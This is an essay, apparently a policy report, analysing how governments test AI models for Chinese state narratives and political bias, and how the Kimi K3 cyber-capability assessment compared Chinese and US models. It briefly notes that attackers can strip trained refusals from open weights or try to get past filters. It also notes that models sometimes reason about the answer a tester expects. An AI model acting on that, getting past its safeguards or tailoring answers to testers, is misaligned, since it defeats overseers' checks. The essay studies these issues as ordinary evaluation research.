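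Official vocabulary can imply a position without arguing for it. Some of the answers in the same study called Taiwan "a provincial-level administrative region of the People's Republic of China". This is false as a description of who runs Taiwan, but it is the standard official wording of Beijing's legal claim, so two graders could reasonably classify it differently. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, used official terms of this kind in routine tasks where nobody had asked about politics. A single label does little harm, but users are less likely to notice it than a political speech.

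Real answers often mix several of these. When researchers in Estonia asked DeepSeek about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, it mentioned international concerns only vaguely and added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue", according to the Center for European Policy Analysis. The vague wording is an omission and the added sentence is an official message, but neither is a plain falsehood.

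Evaluators can count different kinds of answers separately with little extra work. For *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a blogger had a language model label each of 250 answers per model as a refusal, a reframing of facts, a bending of facts or a lie, among other categories. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) rated agreement with the Chinese government and censorship separately. If CAISI did the same, readers could see whether its 26% figure for Chinese reflected falsehoods, slogans or one-sided opinions.

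### How Vals AI measured "pro-China lean"

Ozerov's study, published in October 2026 by the testing company Vals AI, offers a useful alternative to CAISI's design. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions about China, covering facts, opinions and what governments should do. Each answer was scored as critical, mixed or pro-China, and the scores were averaged on a scale from −1 to +1.

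Under Ozerov's definition, an answer has a pro-China lean if it agrees with official positions, "characterizes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or favours government authority in general. An accurate answer can meet this definition. If a model says correctly that poverty in China has fallen a great deal since 1980, it agrees with an official position and could count as leaning. NIST's phrase "inaccurate and misleading", by contrast, implies that the models were wrong. Ozerov's definition at least makes clear whose perspective the scores reflect. Readers who don't share that perspective can still use the scores to compare models, but not to decide which models are right.

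Much of the study shows how unstable such scores are. Most models gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models than for American ones. Telling a model that a company in the United States was using it generally reduced its lean. Forcing models to answer yes or no changed the results, sometimes substantially, and made them more likely to reason about what answer the tester expected. When Ozerov ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, they typically refused less and endorsed fewer official positions.

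The wording of a question has similar effects. Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek says Xi Jinping is a dictator* (2025) asked R1 to calculate the probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and of its success, instead of asking whether China would annex the island. R1 answered that an invasion was unlikely and victory not guaranteed, which does not match Beijing's message. A government test with one fixed set of questions measures how a model responds to those wordings, and other wordings could produce different results.

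Vals AI also lets readers choose how to score refusals, and that choice can reverse the result. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions, answers 30 critically, gives mixed answers to 10 and takes China's side on 20.

| How refusals count | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As neutral (0) | (20 − 30) / 100 | −0.10 |
| As pro-China (+1) | (20 + 40 − 30) / 100 | +0.30 |
| Not at all | (20 − 30) / 60 | −0.17 |

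Counting refusals as pro-China makes sense if the Chinese government wants silence on the subject, but less sense if the model avoids political topics in general. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model refused often, while other recent Chinese models rarely did and endorsed official positions instead, so how refusals are counted matters less for those other models.

Chinese models did not always repeat Beijing's positions, and some criticised the government sharply. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited extensive documentation. Some non-Chinese models, meanwhile, occasionally repeated CCP narratives.

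### Why American models repeat them too

Waight, Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for the last of these findings in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). Drawing on six studies, they argue that governments influence models they don't regulate by putting large amounts of text online, which developers then use for training.

Researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for wording from articles that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official app. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share reached nearly 24%.

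Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by training Meta's Llama 2 further on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country. Training on other Chinese news had a weaker effect.

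Waight and colleagues then tested commercial models in a pre-registered experiment. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and showed the unlabelled pairs to nine research assistants. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they picked it about half the time, as chance would predict. When a language model judged the pairs, the effect was stronger for larger models, at 84% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5.

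The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language, so local media probably supply much of the training text in that language about the country's politics. Waight and colleagues used 4,941 prompts to compare answers in the local language with answers in English. The local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government in countries with less press freedom. This is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that each study alone has other possible explanations. They also can't say how a commercial model would have behaved without state media in its training text, because developers keep their training methods secret.

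The American reference models in CAISI's test are therefore not a neutral baseline, and part of their 2–3% may come from Chinese state media. A high score in Chinese also doesn't prove that a developer trained its model to follow the party line, since GPT-3.5 showed some of the same tendency without any such instruction. Chinese developers may just use more Chinese text. That would explain favourable answers better than it would explain DeepSeek's selective refusals, which look more like deliberate training.

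### The dispute over testing for one state's narratives

The case for a China-only test starts with Chinese law, which obliges developers to control political content. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes a model that "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". If a foreign government orders companies to withhold facts, and Americans use those companies' products, an American agency has good reason to measure how much the products withhold. It doesn't have to test them for every other fault before warning the public about this one.

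There is also good evidence that the harm reaches people with no interest in Chinese politics. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* tested models on questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in countries other than China. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country in question. Such an answer is useless to the person asking, whatever they think of the Chinese government. European governments have also taken an interest. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were adaptations of Qwen. Ozerov found that such adaptations can reduce the political lean but that traces of it may remain.

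Critics reply that a list containing only CCP narratives makes the result one-sided. Hartford, for example, complains that CAISI never tested for American bias. An American model can repeat every doubtful claim its own government has made without lowering its score, because the test doesn't cover those claims. The test can show that DeepSeek repeats Beijing's narratives more often than GPT-5 does, but not that GPT-5 is more truthful about politics in general.

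A list of only Chinese government narratives can also miss faults in Chinese models. CEPA describes an audit by Policy Genome that put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but some of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. CAISI's list would catch those only where Moscow and Beijing make the same claims. A high score also doesn't mean that a model has a generally Chinese outlook. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' values with those of the Chinese and American publics and found American values even in models made in China.

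Both sides have a point, because they are arguing about different claims. Testing for one state's narratives is enough to warn users about that state's censorship, but not to rank countries' models by honesty or neutrality. NIST's sentence about CCP narratives makes only the first claim, though its heading, "DeepSeek models advance Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives", suggests a purpose, which counting answers cannot establish.

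### What a symmetrical test would involve

A symmetrical test would apply one procedure to several governments, including the one running the test. *Cross-Model Audit*, a follow-up by Waight and colleagues, shows that this is practical. It covers nine models and 828 political prompts about six countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Two language models judge which of two answers is more favourable to a country's government, and a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from match results, converts these judgments into scores. If model *i* has favourability score βᵢ, the chance that a judge finds its answer more favourable than model *j*'s is σ(βᵢ − βⱼ), the same logistic curve that CAISI uses for capability. Each model gets one score in Chinese and another in English, both on the same scale, so the effect of language can be measured.

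This audit measures favourability, but a favourable answer can be true, so an evaluator testing for false narratives would also need lists of them. The evaluator could choose governments by a rule that avoids suspicion of favouritism, such as taking the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and then randomly draw the same number of official statements from each. Experts from several countries would sort these into false statements, contested opinions and official vocabulary. To test refusals, the evaluator would need to ask paired questions, for instance about detention in Xinjiang and at Guantánamo Bay, and check whether a model discusses one and avoids the other.

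The results should appear state by state. In this invented example, two models answer questions built on three governments' false statements.

| Whose false statements | Repeated by a Chinese model | Repeated by an American model |
|---|---|---|
| China's | 12% | 3% |
| The United States' | 4% | 10% |
| Russia's | 6% | 3% |
| Simple average | 7.3% | 5.3% |

A China-only test would produce only the first row, with a ratio of four. The average gives a ratio of about 1.4 and hides that each model repeats its own government's narratives most. The full table supports the warning about Chinese narratives just as firmly, and it also shows a French or Brazilian buyer that the American model repeats American government narratives most.

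Random sampling of each government's statements avoids the false equivalence that many people would object to in such a table. They would point out that China's government can jail its critics and compel developers to follow its line, while American newspapers contradict their president every day. They would be right about a test that gave every government a list of, say, 50 falsehoods, because the evaluator would have to search much harder to fill some lists than others. With random sampling, if experts found 60 false statements among 200 from one government and 15 among 200 from another, the evaluator would publish those numbers and use lists of 60 and 15.

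An evaluation can treat governments alike and still find differences between them. Waight and colleagues asked the same models the same kinds of questions about 37 countries and found a clear difference between free and unfree media systems. If they had tested only unfree countries, a critic could have objected that models describe every government favorably in its own language. The comparison with free countries answered that objection, and a symmetrical test could answer a similar one to CAISI's finding about China.

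Choosing the judges would require as much care as compiling the lists. Several of the studies above used American language models to grade answers, and a grader may share the blind spots of the models it grades. Refusals also complicate grading. *Model Audit*, which repeats part of Waight and colleagues' work on newer models, found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts in at least one language and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. It left those prompts out because a refusal usually lost to a real answer under the original rules. Human graders from different countries who didn't know which model wrote each answer would be slower, but a sceptical reader would find them easier to trust.

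A list of American government narratives would go out of date faster than a Chinese one, because an American administration may reverse its predecessor's position within a day of taking office, whereas the Chinese government's narratives come from one party and change slowly. CAISI would also have to publish a list of false statements by the government that employs its staff. It could leave that list to universities or to a partner such as UK AISI, which could let outsiders judge British statements. If CAISI can neither publish the list nor delegate it, it can still publish a China-only test, provided that it doesn't present the result as a general comparison of bias.

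## How China and the United States test models for political content at home

CAISI's count of Chinese Communist Party narratives concerned foreign models, but China and the United States also have rules about the political content of models used at home. China requires companies to have chatbots assessed before offering them to the public, and the United States sets conditions for the models that federal agencies buy. Officials in both countries have had to decide which political answers are acceptable.

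### China's test for public services

China's current rules are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect on November 1, 2025. It was developed from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the new standard, as did several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

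The new standard is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI call for a security assessment, and the 2024 document supplied a clear standard for it, according to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. The "T" in the new standard's number marks it as recommended, but in practice it carries more weight because it supports the filing that companies must complete before launching one of these services.

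An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates the "socialist core values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve virtues, such as patriotism and harmony. Its eight risks include inciting people to subvert state power, undermining national unity and harming the national image, but also promoting terrorism and pornography. The second group covers nine kinds of discrimination. The other three cover commercial violations, personal rights such as privacy, and the accuracy and usefulness of answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

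Companies build their own banks of test questions and update them at least once a month. The standard sets these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| What the test covers | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn for the test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | At least 2,000, with 50 for each core-values or discrimination risk and 20 for each other risk | At least 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks in each check |
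| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500, with 20 for each core-values or discrimination risk | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500, with 20 for each required topic | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the sizes of the banks and the limits on refusals are in an appendix of reference methods, so companies may have some room to use other procedures.

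A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal or "unhealthy" content, and it must answer all others, including those about China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. To pass, a general chatbot therefore has to discuss the political system without harming the national image. This may help explain why, as Ozerov found, most recent Chinese models rarely refused questions about China and instead endorsed official positions.

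Developers of specialised models may leave irrelevant topics out of the must-answer bank, but they then have to put them in the must-refuse bank. A medical assistant could therefore fail for answering a harmless question about Chinese history.

A model could fail about half the political questions and still meet the 90% pass mark, if it made no other mistakes. At the minimum sizes, 400 of the 2,000 content questions would concern core-values risks, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 200 of them, and a model may fail 100 questions in total. The refusal test is stricter, since a model may answer at most 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse.

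Developers can also train for the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retesting it, but it doesn't require developers to keep the training questions out of the final test. A model could therefore pass by learning those questions and still fail on unfamiliar ones.

Companies must also control the training text. They may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or unhealthy, a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks. After filtering, at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items must pass a human check. The experiments by Waight and colleagues suggest that such filtering could change a model's political answers even if nobody trained it to follow the party line.

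Companies can use the standard to assess themselves, and regulators and outside testers can use it as a reference. It doesn't specify which office checks the results for a filing or whether officials use the company's questions or their own. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures with six other bodies.

### American rules for federal purchases

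On July 23, 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out, President Trump signed the White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort a model's answers. Trump said Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

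Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to apply the order in a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The first principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires them to be nonpartisan and not slant answers towards "ideological dogmas".

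Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The second exception is broad enough that a company could apparently sell an agency a model with a political slant as long as it disclosed the slant to users.

Agencies must ask every seller for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, an agency can also request, for example, the developer's hidden instructions to the model or the results of tests for political bias. Vought's example of such a test is prompt pairs, in which a tester sends a model two matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the answers.

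The memo requires no particular benchmark, list of questions or pass mark. An agency can comply by reading the seller's documents without testing the model. This flexibility makes some sense because, as Vought points out, neutrality matters less for a tool that summarises cyber incidents. But two agencies could read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions.

Agencies can also ask whether a developer changed its model to comply with a foreign government's regulations. A company that had adjusted a model to pass the Chinese test would then have to disclose the change.

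The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. Agencies don't have to apply it to models they get under a free open-source licence, but they should still check those models. It also doesn't cover general methods for measuring AI, so it doesn't govern most of CAISI's published evaluations. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

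### What agencies did with the rules in 2026

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. They have since written noticeably different versions of the neutrality rule.

In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) supplied a contract clause that defines neutrality by a model's behaviour. A model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Contractors have to test for bias with question sets that the government defines or approves, using prompt pairs where feasible, and check again every year. The clause doesn't define how large a difference counts as bias. It also excludes management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories.

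The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, rewrote its clause twice. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave DEI as its example of an ideological dogma. The draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles. It also allowed the government to test their models at any time with its own benchmarks, with no obligation to show anyone the questions.

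GSA issued a second draft on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared the two drafts for the law firm Jenner & Block in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The new draft removed the reference to DEI but required contractors to "ensure" compliance, so showing that they had tried to comply would no longer be a defense. The government would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as a reason for acting against a contractor. K. Sophie Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of this draft, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the main complaints.

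GSA softened much of this in the version it issued in late September. It mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, but the government kept the right to test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

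The White House's two principles still apply, even though GSA's wording is gone. Four days after the clause took effect, Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported on a new memo about how the military's purchasing officials should support the principles. OMB's memo also still requires agencies to put them into new contracts, so an agency buying through GSA may need to add its own terms.

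### One question under both systems

Suppose a member of the public in China and an Energy Department employee in the United States each ask a model, "Does our government discriminate against ethnic minorities?" The obvious subjects are Xinjiang and Tibet in China, and policing and affirmative action in the United States. Neither country's rules include this question, so the table shows how a grader would probably apply them.

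| The model's answer | Chinese standard | Energy Department clause |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", with documented examples | Probably fails, for harming the national image or undermining national unity | Might favour one viewpoint, but the duty to be factual protects accurate evidence |
| "No, the law treats everyone equally" | Probably passes | Might favour the opposite viewpoint, and may leave out relevant evidence |
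| The evidence on each side and why people disagree | Could fail because of the critical evidence | Passes |
| A refusal | Passes the content test, but counts against the model if the question is in the must-answer bank | Favours neither side, but could show bias if the model answers the matching question |

The "yes" answer would probably fail in China even if every example were true, because the standard has no exception for accurate statements that harm the national image. The balanced answer would probably fail for the same reason, since it has to repeat some of the criticism to describe the dispute. A refusal is harder to grade. Models must not avoid the topic of ethnicity, but whoever builds the question banks could decide that this question invites separatist content and should be refused.

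The Energy Department's clause prohibits systematic favouritism, so a single answer proves little. A tester would have to try many pairs of questions. One pair might ask the model to explain how federal policy discriminates against minorities and then how it discriminates against white people. If the model answered one request fully and lectured the user about the other, that would be evidence of bias.

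GSA's March draft was less even-handed. An official could easily have seen a "yes" answer as DEI, while a flat "no" did not match any dogma the draft named. Removing the reference to DEI reduced this imbalance. Under the final clause, an official might still call a "yes" answer ideological, though it would be strange to call it unsolicited, since the user had asked the question.

The consequences also differ. In China, a model can fail up to 100 of every 1,000 questions. If it fails more, its developer may be unable to complete the filing and open the service to the public. In the United States, an Energy Department contractor that breaks the clause gets a written notice and time to correct the model. If the contractor doesn't fix it, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the model's functions or end the contract, but the company can still sell the model to other customers.

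### What neutral could mean

The American documents use at least three ideas of neutrality, and the same model can be neutral under one but not another. In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 questions about disputed policies, taking no side on 80, the progressive side on 12 and the conservative side on 8.

This model is probably neutral by the Energy Department's standard. A model that chose sides at random would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time. The model would do much worse on a test for unsolicited ideological content, because it took a side on 20 questions when it could have described the disagreement. The White House's rule on developers prohibits intentional partisan judgments, so an official applying it would also need to know how the company trained the model and why.

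A company could also satisfy one definition by doing worse on another. If it trained this model to take the conservative side on four more questions, the split would be an even 12 to 12, but the model would take sides on 24 questions instead of 20.

Truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict too. Some Americans believe that the 2020 presidential election was stolen, although courts and election officials found no fraud that could have changed the result. If a tester asks for the case for and against this belief, a truthful model should make a stronger case against it. A simple prompt-pair score would record that difference as bias. The memo doesn't rank the two principles. A tester could reduce the problem by using prompt pairs only for questions of value, such as how high taxes should be, and checking factual questions against evidence. But officials would then have to decide which questions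 are factual, and the parties often disagree about that.

The Chinese standard avoids this conflict because it doesn't call for neutrality between political positions. It calls for answers that fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which usually agree on a question about chemistry. But the standard doesn't define "mainstream", which on a political question could mean what most people think or what officials and state media say. Vals AI, by contrast, stated whose perspective its scores of pro-China lean reflect.

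### The arguments over each system

The main criticism of the Chinese documents comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated them. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* says that the 2024 draft of the standard deals with some cybersecurity problems but focuses mainly on blocking content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Most of the 31 risks in the final version have little to do with party politics. The pass marks and question banks support CSET's reading better than the list of risks does, since the standard requires at least 50 content questions for each core-values risk and only 20 for each privacy or commercial risk. However, it also requires 50 for each discrimination risk, so politics isn't the only priority.

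The best defence of the standard is that it specifies how many questions a developer must write, which subjects to cover and what score to reach. Its 5% limit on refusals also addresses the refusal of harmless requests, which CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 didn't measure. A government could keep these good features while removing the rule about the national image, so they don't justify holding a company responsible for true statements that embarrass the state.

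CSET's translators also say it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the Standardization Administration of China's text, because companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

In the United States, the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the White House order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. It was concerned that companies could lose contracts unless they adopted an agency's definition of truth and neutrality. A company that sells one model to both the government and the public might change it for everyone to meet the government's purchase conditions, which could then influence what private users read.

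The main counterargument is in the order itself, which says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A public agency has good reason to reject a tool that favours a party, just as it would reject a partisan training course for its staff. Companies can also limit the effect on other customers by giving an agency's copy of a model separate instructions. This defence is stronger for a rule that covers all parties and viewpoints, like the Energy Department's, than for one that names a single ideology its drafters oppose.

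Both systems let officials decide which political answers are acceptable, but the American one leaves far more room to disagree. A model that criticises the president can stay on the US market, and even a federal agency may buy it if it treats other politicians the same way. American companies also publicly attacked GSA's drafts, and GSA changed the clause after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. China also published a draft of its standard for comment, in May 2024, but a Chinese developer could hardly campaign publicly against its restrictions on harming the national image.

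The Chinese government has disclosed more about its test methods than the American government has. The Chinese standard gives sample sizes and pass marks, though not the questions, while the American rules give neither sample sizes nor pass marks. Both governments have good reason to keep the questions secret, as with any held-out test, but not to keep the pass mark secret or to leave it unset. Without a published pass mark, an American contractor accused of bias could not tell whether its model had failed by a wide margin or the official had just disliked a few answers.

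## The Kimi K3 test and the halt on publishing results

American officials have kept test results as well as pass marks from the public. In June 2026, they reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI still released two more in July, both about Chinese models. One covered GLM-5.2, and the other, a joint test with UK AISI, measured how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks.

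Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2 Thinking, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the model's weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their test results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### What the test found

The evaluators used two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and awards credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack, up to full control of the target. The Last Ones, which UK AISI had also used on DeepSeek V4, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

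The table combines the institutes' figures with the more exact ExploitBench percentages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks that ended in full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

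The size of the gap depends on the measure. Kimi K3 earned about 42% as much ExploitBench credit as the American models but never reached full control. The model could still be harmful, because partial progress could help a skilled attacker who can complete the exploit. Zero successes in 41 tasks is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. They cautioned that the simulated network has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms and contains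 a route its designers put there on purpose.

These results can reassure or alarm readers, depending on their concerns. In the *South China Morning Post* article *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) wrote that the results challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. A hospital's security staff might care more that a model anyone would soon be able to download had completed a network attack and clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier.

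### Unnamed American models

UK AISI and CAISI averaged the results of the American models, which they described only as the most cyber-capable. They didn't name the models or say how many there were.

In its GLM-5.2 assessment, completed 15 days earlier, CAISI had named three American models and published their ExploitBench scores. The next table shows how far Kimi K3 falls short of each.

| Reference model | ExploitBench score | Kimi K3's shortfall (points) |
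|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 8.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 25.0 |
| Unnamed US models (average) | 76.2% | 44.0 |

The comparison is rough because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two reports, so CAISI may have changed the set-up. But a three-point change can't explain the difference between a six-point shortfall and a 44-point one. None of the three named models came near 76.2%, so the July average probably includes at least one stronger model that wasn't in the earlier table.

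Using the newest and strongest models is reasonable if the question is how far Kimi K3 was from the frontier. But without the names of the American models, readers can't look up when they came out, whether the public could use them, or how many months earlier an American model had reached Kimi K3's level. The average also doesn't show how much the models' scores differed. If it covers two models, both could have scored about 76%, or one could have scored 95% and the other 57%.

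The institutes didn't explain the omission. A developer may have asked for confidentiality, or officials may have worried about publicizing which model is best at attacks. But UK AISI has named American models in other cyber tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on the institute's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7.

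### One benchmark for an overall score

CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of overall cyber capability, using the same IRT method as for DeepSeek V4. Kimi K3's position came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions came from more tasks in more areas of cyber work. The institutes disclosed this and gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error.

A wider margin accounts for the chance variation that comes from having only 41 tasks, but not for the chance that ExploitBench is unrepresentative. All 41 tasks concern one component of one browser. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points on ExploitBench but trailed it by about five on CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI's set of hacking exercises. Kimi K3 could likewise be better or worse at other cyber work than its position on the chart implies.

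UK AISI and CAISI ran fewer tests than usual because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they didn't describe. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on servers it controlled. Moonshot wasn't due to release Kimi K3's weights until four days after the results came out, so the evaluators probably had to use someone else's servers.

A partial result published a few days before a model's weights gives defenders some warning, and nobody can recall the weights once they are out. This is a reason to publish early, though the institutes could have waited and run the full set of tests. The word "preliminary" in the title is fair. The institutes updated the page on August 12 but left the single-benchmark score in place, and the main figures still match those that journalists reported in July.

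### Testing with safeguards on or off

UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with system-level safeguards (the filters around a model) switched off. This is the right way to find the most a model can do, because a filter that stops a model halfway through a task lowers its score without showing whether the model could have finished.

Testing a model with its filters off is the wrong way to find out what the public can do with it. The evaluators noted that the public versions have the filters on, but gave no ExploitBench scores for those versions.

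Filters might stop an American model at the very start of some tasks and not affect the others. If the blocked tasks are typical, blocking 58% of all tasks would cut a score of 76.2% to about 32%, roughly level with Kimi K3, and stricter filters would put Kimi K3 ahead. The institutes' results can't show whether filters have this effect, but it is a realistic possibility. The Decoder described the capabilities measured with the filters off as nearly impossible to reach through public services.

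Open weights complicate the comparison because there may be no filter to switch off. A company that hosts Kimi K3 can add one, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out and can also remove the refusals that Moonshot trained into the model. These refusals didn't stop Kimi K3 from attempting attacks in the tests, so removing them might not have raised its scores much. The public can use nearly the full capability of an open-weight model, while a closed model may be able to do much more than the public can get from it.

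The proper test condition depends on the question:

| Question | Closed American model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Which country's developers have built the more capable model? | Filters off | As released |
| What can an ordinary customer do with it? | Filters on | With whatever filters the host adds |
| What can a determined attacker do with it? | Filters on, with attempts to get past them | Trained refusals removed |

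UK AISI and CAISI answered the first question. Their 76.2% is a poor measure of the risk from American models already on sale, but their 32.2% is a fair first estimate of what a criminal could get from Kimi K3. A reader comparing the two numbers could easily conclude that the American models are more dangerous to the public.

In its earlier evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI first measured capability with the American models' filters off. It then turned the filters on for ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages, up to a maximum of 300, each model completed before it began to refuse or the filters blocked it. Mythos Preview, the strongest of the three American models on ExploitBench, wasn't part of this second test. Repeating the second test for Kimi K3 and the unnamed American models would also have answered the customer's question.

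The filters may also affect what competitors can learn. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training a model on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable, a practice called distillation. The Decoder suggested that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on cyber, since Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests and Moonshot could not have collected answers to them. The test results fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if Moonshot had put less effort into cyber training.

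### What a second government adds

UK AISI's participation makes the assessment more credible. Britain has fewer leading AI companies than the United States, so its government has less to gain from a finding that American models are ahead. CAISI would also have needed UK AISI's agreement to slant the results. And UK AISI lists the assessment among its own publications, so American officials couldn't have removed it from public view alone.

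But a joint test is a weaker check than two independent ones, because if the set-up impaired Kimi K3, both institutes would have reported the same wrong result. Both also depend on American developers, who alone can switch off their models' filters, and the two governments are close allies with similar worries about Chinese technology. Involving a second government protects better against deliberate distortion than against a shared mistake or point of view.

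Separate tests with different tasks would be stronger evidence. UK AISI had already estimated in its own study that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The Kimi K3 result is broadly consistent with that, but the institutes didn't state a lag in months for Kimi K3, so the two findings are hard to compare.

### The order to stop publishing

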